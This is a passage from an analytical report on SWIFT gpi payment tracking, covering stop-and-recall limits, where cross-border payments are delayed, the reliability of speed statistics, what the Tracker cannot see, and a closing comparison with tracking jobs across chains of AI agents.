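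Only a bank can make a request, so a payer who spots a mistake has to contact its own bank first. SWIFT's overview calls the bank that asks the "requesting agent", but doesn't specify whether this can be an intermediary or only the bank that started the payment. A payer's bank might not offer the service. Under the rules Swift (2019) set for payment software, gpi banks had to be able to receive and answer requests, but sending them was optional.

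### What gets past the block

The SWIFT network can only stop a payment by rejecting a message that a bank tries to send. Many payments go directly from the first bank to the last, so once the first instruction has been sent, there is no second one to block. SWIFT's 2018 sales overview therefore overstated what the service could do when it said a payment could be stopped immediately "no matter where it is" in a gpi chain.

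The same applies to the instruction in a cover payment, which also goes straight to the recipient's bank. The 2018 overview describes the block for the MT 103 and does not mention the cover message.

An intermediary can also forward a payment through a domestic system such as Fedwire, where SWIFT has no message to reject. If an intermediary has wrongly given the payment a new UETR, the block applies only to the old one. In both cases the request may still reach the intermediary in time, but the intermediary's staff or software would have to act on it.

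The earlier US$10,000 payment shows how the chances change over time. Bank B forwarded it to Bank C at 11:40 on Monday, and C credited its customer at 10:20 on Tuesday. Suppose the payer discovers that the invoice was fake and Bank A sends a request at one of these times:

| Time of request | Where the money is | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:30 | Bank B | SWIFT rejects B's message to C at 11:40, and B agrees to cancel |
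| Mon 15:00 | Bank C, not yet credited | C notices the request and holds the payment |
| Tue 11:00 | The recipient's account | C agrees to return the money, usually with its customer's consent |

SWIFT planned to measure whether a bank replied the same day and decided within ten days. C could credit its customer at 16:00 on Monday, reply "pending" at 17:00, and meet the same-day deadline without protecting the payer.

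A block can also harm an honest recipient. The Tracker can check whether a request is valid, but not whether a fraud occurred. A buyer who regretted a purchase could falsely claim fraud, and the supplier might wait ten days for the money while an intermediary investigated. This is one reason to let the bank holding the payment refuse a request.

### After the recipient has the money

SWIFT's rules leave the return of credited money to "existing market practice". According to Oracle's list, a bank may need its customer's permission to debit the account. It may also want an indemnity, which is the requesting bank's promise to cover any loss if the cancellation turns out to be wrong.

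The bank can refuse because the customer objects or has not replied, because regulations prevent the return, or because the account is closed or has too little money left. (Oracle prints most of these reasons under "interim" and the request for permission under "reject", but the wording of the codes suggests that it has swapped the two headings.)

Recalls made after the recipient's account is credited should therefore work better for mistakes than for fraud. A supplier who has been paid twice by mistake has a business relationship to protect and will probably agree to return the second payment. A fraudster can refuse, ignore the bank or empty the account. The bank may have legal powers to freeze the money, but these come from local law, not the gpi rulebook.

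### Forty seconds to reach the bank

SWIFT's *Spotlight on Speed* (2026) reports that half of the payments on its network now reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds, and three quarters within ten minutes. The money can then wait there much longer before it reaches the customer's account. IT Finanzmagazin's *Bankenschelte von Swift* (2026) reports that this last stage takes up 80% of a payment's total time on average. In about a third of the 40 receiving countries that SWIFT studied, the median wait was around an hour.

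Suppose a payer sends money at 10:00:00 and it reaches the recipient's bank at 10:00:40. At 10:10 the payer notices a wrong digit in the account number and phones their own bank, which sends a request to stop the payment at 10:20. The network block is useless by then because the payment has already reached the recipient's bank. If that bank takes the typical hour to credit the payment, it will do so at about 11:00, which leaves it about 40 minutes to act on the request.

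On faster routes, a person has no time to phone the bank and stop a payment before it arrives. Under SWIFT's new retail scheme, one payment from Turkey to Spain arrived in 15 seconds and one from Australia to India in 37 seconds.

Victims of fraud often take much longer to discover it. A company that is emailed false bank details for a supplier may learn the truth only when the real supplier asks why it has not been paid, perhaps weeks later. By then, even the slowest receiving bank would have credited the money. The sender's bank has a better chance of stopping the payment if its own software flags it within seconds and automatically sends a stop request.

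A shared reference speeds up both the payment and the attempt to stop it. But software can process the payment unattended, while the attempt to stop it usually begins when a person notices something wrong.

SWIFT also wants payments to arrive faster, which would leave less time to stop them. It recommends that countries use their domestic instant payment systems for the last part of a cross-border payment. The G20 wants payments to take no more than an hour from end to end by the end of 2027. SWIFT plans to make stop and recall compulsory for every bank at the same time, but by then payments on many routes may be too fast to stop.

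### How often does it work?

There are no public figures on how many requests banks make, how many succeed or how quickly the money comes back. SWIFT could count the requests and the answers, since both pass through the Tracker. Even then, a "cancelled" answer would be the bank's own report, and SWIFT could not tell from the count whether the payer had been refunded.

The published evidence is anecdotal. Finextra's report on gpi's 2019 results quoted a claim, without figures, that banks had used the service "to fend off suspected fraud attempts". In a June 2021 SWIFT case study, J.P. Morgan said that stop and recall worked "better and faster than before". The bank had needed several months to change its systems and train its staff, and SWIFT had helped by showing it which requests it was answering too late.

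J.P. Morgan also complained to Swift that some banks still bypassed the Tracker and sent cancellation requests directly to J.P. Morgan. Such a request presumably does not add the payment's UETR to the cancellation list. If J.P. Morgan has already sent the payment on, its staff must again forward the request by hand.

Few of the more than 11,500 institutions on SWIFT's network seem to send requests through the stop and recall service. SWIFT's *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly* mentions over 100 institutions, and its *Case Management* reports more than 200 banks on a newer service that includes stop and recall. Banks outside gpi can subscribe to the newer service, but until November 2027 any bank may still send cancellations directly to another bank.

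An earlier version of Swift's *Case Management* set the compulsory date a year sooner, in November 2026. When the rule takes effect, it will cover more kinds of payment, and all eligible banks will get access without a subscription. Stop and recall began with customer payments because the Tracker could not yet follow transfers between banks on their own account. Swift has since run a pilot for those transfers.

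### Investigations are still slow

Many problems can be resolved by getting more information rather than cancelling the payment. A bank may need a missing address, or a sanctions team may want to know who owns the company being paid. The Tracker shows which bank has stopped the payment, but someone still has to supply the information.

The average payment investigation took 200 hours in 2024, the same as in 2019, according to Swift's *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025). About 1–3% of payments lead to an enquiry, and each case involves five to ten manual steps. Banks still pass many questions from one intermediary to the next, and more than 72% of the data fields in the messages they use are free text, which software cannot easily interpret.

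The flat average may hide some progress. If banks now use the Tracker to answer simple questions without opening a case, the remaining cases will be harder on average. SWIFT's figures do not separate this effect from a real lack of improvement.

In April 2025 SWIFT launched an enhanced version of Case Management, which handles cancellations and investigations. It sends questions directly to the bank that can answer them, fills in details from the original payment and reminds banks that have not replied. It can answer some questions itself from the Tracker's data.

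SWIFT projects time savings of up to 80% on simple cross-border cases. For complex ones, such as sanctions enquiries, it expects to save only 15%, or about two days out of 14. Software can deliver an enquiry sooner, but a company still has to find its ownership documents. These projections come from SWIFT's own business case for the service and assume that most banks will use it.

SWIFT is making this service compulsory in two steps. According to SWIFT's *Transforming exceptions and investigations* (2026), every bank had to be able to receive the new investigation requests by November 2026, but could still reply with an old MT 199 message. From November 2027, banks must send requests and replies through Case Management. SWIFT started with the largest banks because they handle most investigations. In May 2026, half of the banks it had targeted were using the service or due to start by November.

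### Checks before the money leaves

A bank that finds a mistake before sending a payment can stop it without anyone else's cooperation. In its 2018 workshops with banks and companies, SWIFT found that half of the problems that kept payments from going through automatically arose at the final credit to the recipient. Another 20% concerned the route, and 15% came from incomplete text, most often a missing payment-purpose code.

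In July 2021, SWIFT opened a service that lets banks verify a payee's details before they send the money, FF News reported. This can catch the wrong digit that the payer in the earlier example noticed ten minutes too late. It is less reliable against fraud, because a fraudster's account may be valid. To catch fraud, the bank also has to compare the account holder's name with the name the payer entered, and a fraudster can sometimes persuade the payer to enter a name that matches.

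Other tools look for unusual behaviour. SWIFT's Payment Controls, initially aimed at smaller banks, can hold or reject a payment that does not fit a bank's normal pattern, according to Retail Banker International. SWIFT announced AI-based fraud detection in October 2024, and in September 2025 it reported on a trial in which banks in different countries combined their data to spot fraud. These checks can delay legitimate payments, but the payer still has the money during the delay, whereas recovering a payment that was wrongly let through may require the recipient's consent.

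## Did tracking make payments faster?

Payments over SWIFT now travel quickly between banks, but no published study shows that tracking is the reason. The tracking data are better evidence of where payments lose time. Most of the delay comes in the last mile, after a payment reaches the recipient's bank and before the bank credits the recipient's account.

### What the central bank study found

The most careful study is still the one Nilsson and colleagues published in 2022 through the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures. They analysed about 20 million payments from September and October 2020, covering 141 countries and dependent territories. They used the UETR to time each payment from when the sender's bank sent the instruction to when the recipient's bank credited its customer. They included only payments with a confirmed credit.

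Half of these payments took less than 1 hour 38 minutes. The mean was 8 hours 36 minutes because a minority of very slow payments raised the average. On the fastest routes the median was under five minutes, and on several of the slowest it was more than two days. The median was below 15 minutes for payments to North America and parts of Europe, but more than 22 hours for payments to northern Africa and to southern and central Asia.

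The study's main finding was that intermediaries caused little of this delay. They handled 78% of payments in less than five minutes, whereas recipients' banks credited only 33% that quickly. The average payment spent almost eight hours at the recipient's bank. If every intermediary had forwarded every payment instantly, payments would have arrived less than an hour sooner on average.

Each extra intermediary added some time, but on average much less than the last bank took, which suggests that long chains of correspondent banks were not the main cause of slow payments. The number of time zones between the banks made no measurable difference, but payments from east to west were nearly 30 minutes faster than those going the other way, possibly because fewer of them arrived at night. The amount of the payment had little effect on speed.

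### Why some countries are slower

Nilsson and colleagues compared the time payments spent at the recipient's bank with 75 facts about the recipient's country. Payments took longer in countries with strict capital controls (legal limits on money entering or leaving) and where banks were offline for more of the day. They were faster in richer countries and countries with more banks.

The table shows how much of the variation in these times some of the characteristics could explain. The last column shows the smallest share each one added when the researchers paired it with each other characteristic in turn.

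| Characteristic | Time at the recipient's bank | Explained on its own | Smallest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income per person | Shorter | 22.3% | 3.0% |
| Stricter capital controls | Longer | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| More banks | Shorter | 15.0% | 2.1% |
| Longer offline hours | Longer | 7.7% | 1.4% |

Capital controls look important on their own, but they add very little to the prediction once a country's income is included. Poorer countries tend to have stricter controls, so the two characteristics largely predict the same delays. With only two months of data, the researchers could not test whether payments sped up after a country relaxed its controls. They could tell whether each characteristic was associated with slower or faster payments, but not how many hours of delay it caused.

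In October 2020, Swift said that currency controls slowed payments more than anything else. It reported that 38% of gpi payments reached the recipient's account within 30 minutes, and close to 50% when it left out countries with regulatory barriers and capital controls. But many of those countries also have lower incomes and shorter banking hours, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the controls.

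Nilsson and colleagues counted a bank as offline during the hours when it sent no confirmations. They would therefore wrongly count a bank as offline for most of the day if it credited customers throughout but reported the credits in one evening batch.

### How far to trust the study

One of the four authors worked at SWIFT, and all the payment data came from SWIFT. The other three worked at the committee's secretariat, the Bank of England and the National Bank of Belgium, which leads oversight of SWIFT. SWIFT benefits from a finding that places most of the delay outside its network, and outsiders have no comparable data to check it against. The central bankers' involvement makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but they still relied on what the last bank in each payment chain had reported.

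A bigger problem is that the sample covered 48% of SWIFT's cross-border payments by number. Half of those, or 24% of all payments, took less than 1 hour 38 minutes. The true share below that time could be anywhere from 24%, if every missing payment was slower, to 76%, if every one was faster. It is probably in the lower half of that range, because a bank with software good enough to confirm payments automatically is also likely to credit them quickly.

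The study also measured time differently at the two stages. It counted every hour between banks, but left out nights, weekends and public holidays at the recipient's bank. Suppose a payment reaches the recipient's bank at 17:00 on Friday, an hour before closing, and the bank credits it at 10:00 on Monday, an hour after opening. The study would count two hours for this stage, although the recipient waited 65.

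This makes the headline times shorter than those customers experienced. It does not weaken the main finding, because the study understated only the time taken by the stage it found to be slowest. Nilsson and colleagues also measured both stages with the same clock and reached the same conclusions.

Late reports could push the result in the other direction. According to the 2024 edition of *Spotlight on Speed*, SWIFT's series of reports on payment times, some differences between countries may arise because banks are slow to update the tracking information. If a bank gives the time of its report as the time it credited the account, the reporting delay counts as part of the last mile. Nobody has published an estimate of how common this is.

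### Reaching the bank and reaching the customer

SWIFT's newer figures confirm that payments move quickly between banks. They also show why it matters which finishing line a figure uses.

| Period | Reached the recipient's bank | Reached the recipient's account |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | Not given | 38% within 30 minutes, 92% within 24 hours |
| 2024 | 90% within an hour | 43% within an hour |
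| January–March 2025 | 75% within 10 minutes | Not given |
| November 2026 | 50% within 40 seconds, 75% within 10 minutes | Not given |

The reported share of payments arriving within ten minutes was 75% in both early 2025 and late 2026. Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026), published in July, gave the same figure and attributed around 80% of the total time to the last mile. Swift repeated both figures in November. In 2025 it had put the last mile at more than 80%, so the split between the last mile and the earlier stage has barely changed.

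The 80% is a share of the total time, so it cannot show on its own whether recipients' banks are getting faster. If a payment takes ten minutes to reach the recipient's bank and 40 more to reach the account, the last mile is 80% of the total. If the first stage drops to five minutes, the last mile becomes 89% of the total, even though it still takes 40 minutes.

Arrival at the bank is also the wrong measure for the G20's speed target. By the end of 2027, the G20 wants 75% of cross-border payments to reach the recipient within an hour of the payer's instruction, and the rest within one business day. SWIFT described its 2026 figures as well ahead of this target, and Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, repeated the comparison. IT Finanzmagazin pointed out that SWIFT's 40-second figure measures only the time until a payment reaches the bank, while the G20 target includes the time it takes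 to reach the customer's account.

SWIFT has itself confused arrival at the recipient's bank with settlement in the customer's account in its releases. Swift (2024) announced that 87% of wholesale payments to Africa were settling in customers' accounts within an hour. Two years later, the official figure for Africa was 26%. Payments to Africa cannot plausibly have slowed that much, and the same release put the worldwide share at only 43% for payments of all sizes. The 87% was probably the share of payments that reached the recipient's bank within an hour.

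The official figures come from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators and monitors progress towards the G20 targets. It published its latest report on 16 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the main results:

| Type of payment | Within an hour, 2023 | Within an hour, 2026 | Within one business day, 2023 | Within one business day, 2026 |
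|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 53.8% | 57.0% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Retail | 34.2% | 32.9% | 74.0% | 59.8% |
| Remittances | 52.6% | 60.0% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

Only the wholesale row is much use for judging gpi. It uses SWIFT data on payments of at least US$100,000. The other two rows count services rather than payments, and the retail figures are based on the times providers quote in advance, not on how long payments actually took. The apparent sharp fall in next-day retail payments may therefore be partly due to providers quoting more cautious times.

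The share of wholesale payments that reached the account within an hour rose by 3.2 percentage points in three years. At that pace, it would take about 17 more years to reach 75%. The gaps between regions are much larger than this gain. The share was 74.2% for payments to North America, 28.8% for Asia-Pacific and 26% for Africa.

A year earlier, the Financial Stability Board had warned in its *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) that satisfactory worldwide improvement by 2027 was unlikely. It blamed, among other things, inefficient capital controls, conflicting rules on privacy and money laundering, and the long time it takes to replace payment infrastructure. Tracking can reveal the resulting delays, but banks cannot fix these problems by sending better status reports.

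### Was tracking the cause?

Because intermediaries added little time, Nilsson and colleagues concluded that the gpi agreement, with its promise of same-day use of the money, "increases payment speed". But their sample contained only tracked payments, so they could not know how long the same banks would have taken without gpi. Large correspondent banks had good commercial reasons to automate their work anyway.

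Tracked payments are hard to compare with untracked ones because the timing data come from the tracking itself. Before gpi, nobody systematically recorded when money reached the recipient's account. The older estimates of several days came largely from companies selling faster alternatives, so they cannot serve as a baseline.

Comparing early gpi members with other banks also would not show whether tracking made payments faster. The first members were mostly large banks with modern software, and would probably have been faster than the others even without gpi. A fair test would compare the same bank's payment times on the same routes before and after it joined.

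SWIFT could run part of that test. Every payment instruction carries a UETR, so SWIFT can see how long an intermediary takes to forward one, whether or not that bank belongs to gpi. It could also compare the currencies a bank included in gpi with those it left out. SWIFT does not appear to have published either comparison. Testing the last mile would require the recipient banks' own ledgers, because there are no confirmations from before a bank began sending them.

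A rough comparison of published figures shows no clear sign that payments sped up as tracking spread. In spring 2020, 38% of gpi payments reached the account within 30 minutes. That autumn, half took less than 1 hour 38 minutes, so the share that arrived within an hour in 2020 was probably between 38% and 50%. In 2024, when confirmation had been compulsory for almost four years, it was 43%.

This check could miss a real gain. SWIFT added slower banks to the figures as they began to confirm their payments, which would worsen the average even if every bank had improved. SWIFT may also have treated nights and holidays differently in the two years. Still, if tracking had greatly shortened the time to credit, there should be some sign of it in the figures, and it is hard to find any.

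For wholesale payments there is a small gain to explain, and several other things changed in the same years:

- Banks completed the switch to ISO 20022 messages on 22 November 2025, as Business Wire reported. Richer and better-organised data mean fewer payments that an employee has to repair.
- More countries built domestic systems that work around the clock, and several central banks extended the hours of their systems for large payments.
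- SWIFT introduced checks on the recipient's details before a payment leaves.
- Chains may have become shorter. In 2020, about 71% of payments went directly or through one intermediary, compared with 86% in 2024, though SWIFT may have counted them differently.

When the Financial Stability Board reported in 2026 that wholesale payments had become faster, it cited SWIFT's explanation, which listed better data after the switch to ISO 20022, upgraded infrastructure and less manual work, but not tracking. Tracking could still have made payments faster before 2023, because the comparison starts that year, when tracking was already compulsory. The final switch to ISO 20022 in November 2025 cannot explain the whole gain, since the Board had reported faster wholesale payments the month before.

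Even a clear speed-up after 2017 would not have shown that tracking made payments faster, because gpi introduced a same-day commitment and published scores along with it. A bank might have processed payments faster because of the deadline, because its correspondents could compare it with rivals, or because it could see its own bottlenecks for the first time. The speed score may have done little to speed up the last mile, since a bank could satisfy it with an interim status report.

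Tracking could plausibly have sped up intermediaries the most, because the sender's bank can replace a slow intermediary but not the recipient's bank. This would explain why intermediaries are fast in the data and recipients' banks are not, but a simpler explanation also fits: intermediaries are mostly large, automated banks.

Tracking could also shorten individual delays, such as when the last bank is waiting for a document from the payer. SWIFT recommended in 2020 that banks respond faster to such requests, but it has not published how often payers act because of a status report, or how many hours this saves.

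### What tracking revealed about the delay

There is a stronger case that tracking helps identify what slows payments down. In 2020 SWIFT described compliance queries as a significant block on speed. According to the 2025 edition of *Spotlight on Speed*, however, most sanctions and money-laundering checks take seconds or minutes, and the few payments that need deeper investigation have only a minor effect on the overall figures.

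SWIFT now ranks reporting rules first among the causes of delay, followed by currency controls, the lack of systems that run around the clock, and manual work. This ranking is informed opinion, based partly on conversations with banks and authorities, and nobody has estimated how many hours each cause adds. SWIFT said it was researching the link between currency controls and speed, which Nilsson and colleagues had not been able to measure.

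The reporting problem shows how a detailed diagnosis could help. Many countries require banks to record the purpose of incoming payments for their balance-of-payments statistics. Few accept the purpose the sender gave, so the last bank has to ask the recipient. Banks often hold the money until the recipient answers, because they doubt that a customer who has already been paid will bother to reply. SWIFT found that regulators had not intended this delay and might not know about it.

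A regulator told of the problem could let banks credit the customer first and collect the purpose afterwards, or accept the sender's code. Either change could save hours on every affected payment. The Tracker shows that payments to a particular country stall after arrival, but people still have to find out why, and the regulator has to change the rule.

SWIFT is trying to use the data to bring about such changes. In July 2026 it announced an index and a "playbook" that show where payments slow down in each market and suggest remedies. In November it called for tracking to continue through domestic payment systems, which IT Finanzmagazin says already happens in some markets. If payments in those markets become faster, it will again be hard to tell whether tracking was the cause, because those markets are also using instant payment systems for the final stage.

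The Financial Stability Board likewise says in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border* (2026) that further progress depends on what individual countries, companies and international organisations do. SWIFT has known for years that the last mile is the slow part of a payment, but knowing this has not yet been enough to remove the delay. The last mile took up about four fifths of the time in both 2025 and 2026.

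### Did banks get fewer enquiries?

Tracking can save banks work more directly than it can save payers time. Banks can look up a payment instead of tracing it along the chain, which saves work even if the payment arrives no sooner.

There is little evidence for the size of this saving, and nearly all of it comes from SWIFT or from work that SWIFT paid for. Queries at the Middle Eastern bank fell by 95% after it began showing customers the status of their payments, so the figure is not evidence about banks that don't share that information. A promotional paper is also more likely to feature a bank with such a large fall than one where queries stayed high.

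Tracking should reduce simple questions about where a payment is much more than it reduces difficult cases, so a fall in customer queries does not mean an equal fall in investigations between banks.

At SWIFT's enquiry rate of 1–3%, a bank that sends 10,000 payments a month handles 100 to 300 enquiries. No comparable figure exists from before gpi, so we can't tell whether the rate has fallen. But the average investigation was no shorter in 2024 than in 2019.

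Tracking's effect on banks' costs is just as uncertain. In its 2020 paper on gpi, SWIFT called investigations time-consuming and costly but did not estimate their cost, while presenting a service to help banks resolve them. To estimate the saving, a bank would have to compare its enquiries and the staff hours spent on them before and after it started tracking, then subtract what it spent on software and on confirming other banks' payments. A small bank that mostly receives money could end up with a net cost.

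## What can the Tracker not see?

About a quarter of payments over SWIFT still had no confirmed outcome in spring 2026, partly because some banks ignore the reporting rule. The Tracker would have gaps even if every bank obeyed the rule, because it records only messages that cross SWIFT's network and reports that banks send, and some payments end at a bank that provides neither.

### Payments that leave SWIFT

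Suppose a customer of a London bank sends US$5,000 to a member of a small credit union in Ohio that has no SWIFT connection. The London bank instructs a New York bank over SWIFT, and the New York bank forwards the payment over Fedwire and reports to the Tracker that it has done so. This may be the last update the London bank gets. The credit union might credit its member within minutes, or hold the money for a week because the account number is wrong, and the Tracker would show the same status in both cases.

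Neither American institution has broken a rule. The New York bank reported the transfer, as Swift requires. The credit union received its instruction over Fedwire, so it has no duty to report to Swift.

If the last bank belongs to gpi and the domestic message carries the gpi data, SWIFT's 2018 guide for domestic payment systems makes that bank responsible for updating the Tracker. The bank needs the UETR to tell which record to update. If a domestic system had no agreed place for the gpi data, the forwarding bank left it out and the payment continued as an ordinary domestic transfer.

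SWIFT also had less power to enforce reporting on these payments. It did not know when the last bank had received a domestic instruction, so it could not measure how long the bank took. According to SWIFT's 2018 FAQ, the Observer left payments over other networks out of its scores. A gpi bank could have neglected every payment that reached it through a domestic system without lowering its score.

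### Which domestic systems carry the reference

Swift (2017) announced in March that Fedwire and CHIPS, a privately run US system for large payments, had agreed on how their messages would carry the gpi reference. By October 2018, SWIFT counted more than 55 domestic and regional systems that exchanged gpi payments. But in 2017 it had already counted 56 systems connected to its own network, so the later figure is not evidence of progress outside that network.

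The main systems for large dollar and euro payments now support the UETR. It is mandatory on every Fedwire message that moves money, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Format Frequently Asked Questions*. The PIE task force's *Fostering ISO 20022 Harmonisation* (2026), a report by an industry group, lists what each system still has to change to meet international data guidelines. It lists no change to the UETR for Fedwire, CHIPS or the euro area's T2 and EURO1. Other systems are further behind:

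| System | Country or region | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fedwire, CHIPS | United States | UETR supported |
| T2, EURO1 | Euro area | UETR supported |
| NPP | Australia | UETR in a substitute field, with its own field due by the end of 2026 |
| CIPS | China | UETR support due with a 2026 upgrade |
| NG-RTGS | India | UETR support due with a 2027 upgrade |
| CERTIS | Czech Republic | Own format, no plan to adopt ISO 20022 |
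| International ACH | United States | Older format, no confirmed plan to adopt ISO 20022 |

The entry for China seems to conflict with SWIFT's 2018 guide, in which the head of CIPS said that tracking of gpi payments in China's currency had been "non-broken" since January 2017. CIPS adopted ISO 20022 in 2015, before gpi existed, so its messages had no field for a UETR. Banks presumably put the reference in a field meant for something else, as Australian banks did. This can make tracking possible even through a system with an old format, but only if the receiving bank's software is set up to read the reference from that field.

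A domestic system can carry the UETR to the next bank without reporting to the Tracker, and that bank still has to use the reference. Under SWIFT's guide, a bank outside gpi could decide whether to pass on a UETR it had received through a domestic system.

The reference can also change on the way. Fedwire checks that a UETR has the right format, but not that it is unique. When a bank employee enters a payment by hand in the Federal Reserve's own program, the program generates a UETR, but a payment from abroad already has one. If the New York bank retyped the US$5,000 payment and the program gave it a new UETR, the credit union would receive a reference that the London bank did not recognise. The Federal Reserve's FAQ does not explain how to avoid this.

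T2 compares seven details of payment orders, including the message reference or UETR, to avoid processing the same order twice (Bundesbank, *User Requirements Document for T2*, 2026). This check does not show whether the recipient's bank has credited its customer.

The Tracker can also lose the link between a payment and its return. ISO 20022 has a message for returns, which keeps the original UETR. Singapore's system for large payments does not use it, so banks there send the money back as a new payment. The PIE task force warns that a new payment with a new UETR loses its link to the original. A London bank whose payment to Singapore failed might then receive money that its software could not match to anything it had sent. Japan plans to introduce the return message in 2028, while Singapore has set no date.

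International guidelines call for a UETR on every cross-border payment by the end of 2027, but nobody can force these systems to follow them. The BIS's *Harmonised ISO 20022 data requirements for enhancing cross-border payments* (2023), which sets out the guidelines, stresses that they are not regulation and that banks would not reject a payment for ignoring them. During the consultation, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, warned that requiring the UETR could cause "significant complexities" for payments outside SWIFT (IIF (2023)).

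### Confirmations without fees

Even when a payment stays on SWIFT all the way, the Tracker may not show every deduction, because banks outside gpi have to confirm a credit but do not have to disclose what they deducted.

The payer's bank may not notice the omission. When a bank outside gpi confirms a payment from a gpi member, the Tracker sends the member a confirmation in the usual gpi format, with the gpi service code. Swift warns members to expect fewer details in some of these confirmations. If a member's software treats a missing fee as zero, the member will wrongly tell the payer that the last bank charged nothing.

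The payer's bank can sometimes work out the last bank's fee by comparing the amount that bank received with the amount it credited. This stops working when the last bank converts the money. Suppose it receives US$9,980 and confirms a credit of 178,143 pesos. It may have used a rate of 17.85 pesos to the dollar and charged no fee, or a rate of 18 and charged 1,497 pesos. The payer cannot tell how much of the cost was a fee and how much was a poor exchange rate.

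### Does anyone check the account?

SWIFT cannot check a confirmation against the recipient's account. If the payer had agreed to cover all the charges on a US$10,000 payment, the last bank could have credited only US$9,985 and still passed the 2018 fee check by reporting US$10,000.

A bank's auditors or supervisors can see both its confirmations and its ledger, so they could compare the two. But a confirmation is a message to other banks, not an entry in the accounts, so an ordinary financial audit might never include it.

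That leaves the recipient, who can see the account but usually not the confirmation. If a bank reports a credit that it never makes, the payer and the recipient will probably disagree about whether the money arrived, and the bank will have to explain. Smaller errors are much more likely to go unnoticed. For example, if a bank reports a credit at ten in the morning but makes it at four in the afternoon, few recipients would investigate, and most would never learn of the difference. The Tracker is therefore better evidence that a payment arrived than of exactly when it did.

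### When a true status explains little

A correct status can also leave the payer unsure why a payment is pending. In 2018, South African banks reported G003, the code for missing documents, while they waited for the recipient's instructions.

Suppose a British company pays a supplier in Johannesburg on 1 March. The Tracker shows G003 that evening and still shows it on 9 March. The supplier may be on holiday, preparing its reply or unwilling to take the money. The code is the same in each case, and it doesn't show how long the supplier has left to answer. If no answer comes, the bank may eventually reject the payment.

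In the earlier US$10,000 example, G003 was useful because the payer could send the missing invoice. Here the payer can only ask the supplier to contact its bank. This is still better than not knowing which bank has the money, but the payer must know South African practice to understand the status.

The 2018 FAQ does not give the reason for the practice, but exchange-control reporting is a likely one. In slides from May 2026, the PIE task force listed South Africa among the countries where official reporting of foreign payments happens through channels separate from the payment message. The Tracker would not show whether a recipient had completed such a report.

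These delays also distorted SWIFT's statistics. The Observer stopped following payments after ten days and listed the processing time of any still waiting as "not available". Its processing-time figures therefore omitted some of the slowest payments, which made South African banks look faster than they were.

### What customers can see

Companies and individuals depend on their banks for access to the Tracker's data. Treasury Today reported that corporate treasurers at the 2018 Sibos, SWIFT's annual conference, welcomed gpi but complained about this dependence. Some banks did not pass gpi data on to companies. Others showed it only on their online banking sites, which was little use to a company with too many payments to look up by hand.

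Recipients had the most to complain about, because they could not track incoming payments and banks did not have to print the UETR on account statements. A supplier might receive US$9,965 with no reference connecting it to the US$10,000 its customer had sent, even though every bank in the chain had that reference.

Recipients can now track incoming payments if their bank arranges it. In an announcement reproduced in FF News' *Swift Standardises Payments End-to-End and Gives Banks Ready-to-Use Tracking Services*, Swift said that one of the drug company Roche's main banks had enabled it to directly access tracking data on payments it sent and received. Swift also offered banks a ready-made tracking service that they could provide to corporate customers under their own names. It had developed the plan with 25 banks and 20 large companies, including Airbus and Saudi Aramco.

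Another problem the service addresses is that a company with accounts at several banks gets tracking data in a different format from each. But a bank still has to switch the service on. Swift's current guidance says gpi members can build tracking into their customer services, not that they must. A small supplier has much less bargaining power than Roche, so it may still have to ask its customer for news of a payment.

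Progress on account statements is harder to find. The BIS guidelines cover messages between banks and the instructions that customers send to their banks, but set no rules for statements, so a bank could follow them fully and still leave the UETR out of its statements. Some financial firms do encourage its use for matching incoming money. *Cross-border Payments and Reporting (CBPR+)* (2026), from the securities settlement company Clearstream, recommends that clients include the UETR or another end-to-end reference when they give notice of money they expect to receive. To include the UETR, the client must first get it from the payer.

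A UETR on every statement would simplify bookkeeping. It would also let a recipient with access to the tracking data use software to compare the date and amount on the statement with the bank's confirmation. Someone outside the bank would then have a routine way to catch false or careless reports.

### One payment at a time

The Tracker follows individual payments and does not show why anyone made them or whether they belong together. If a company pays for one shipment in three instalments, the payments have unrelated UETRs. If a fraudster splits US$90,000 into ten transfers through different banks, those have unrelated UETRs too. The remittance text may name an invoice, and a payment message can include a purpose code, such as PENS for a pension, but both usually depend on what the payer chooses to disclose. SWIFT can look for suspicious patterns in its separate account statistics, but a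 bank that looks up one of the fraudster's ten payments in the Tracker will see an ordinary transfer that reached its destination.

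## Would the same design work for a chain of AI agents?

A shared reference would help companies find out where a job has stalled as it passes between their AI agents. But one UETR-like code per job would not be enough, because agents can split a job, combine it with others or renegotiate it along the way. Agents also have nothing like the ledger entry that establishes whether a payment has arrived.

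### Who has made the comparison?

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on institutions for economies of AI agents, describes a system close to this design. In one of its scenarios, an agent sends 841 payment instructions through SWIFT gpi and logs the UETR of each. Another agent assembles a record of everything the agents did, from the arrival of the batch to the last payment, and anchors it on a blockchain.

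The scenario uses gpi to track payments, not as a model for tracking agents. The UETRs follow the payments through the banks, and a separate record covers the agents' own work. The scenario also shows how easily people can read too much into a status. SWIFT's tracker reports that banks acknowledged all 841 instructions within 4 minutes 48 seconds, but acknowledgement does not mean that the recipient has the money.

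Other papers describe the problem without using gpi as a model. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) argues that existing protocols for agent commerce do not define how to represent or order events across several organisations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an "accountability gap" in which it can become unclear who is responsible for the result when one agent delegates to another. Both papers support the case for better records, but applying gpi's design to chains of agents is an inference from how payments and agent protocols work.

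### One order, four firms

Suppose a hotel's agent orders 40 tables for US$12,000 from a furniture maker's agent. The furniture maker's agent books delivery through a carrier's agent and asks a payment firm's agent to collect the money. Each agent belongs to a different firm, and the hotel ordered only from the furniture maker.

The hotel's agent creates a reference for the order. All four firms attach it to their messages and report to a shared tracker. When the tables are late, the hotel looks up the reference. The tracker shows that the payment firm has collected the money and that the carrier is holding the tables because a customs form lacks the hotel's tax number. The hotel can send the number immediately, much as Bank A's customer could send the missing invoice. Without the reference, the hotel would have to ask the furniture maker, which would have to ask the carrier.

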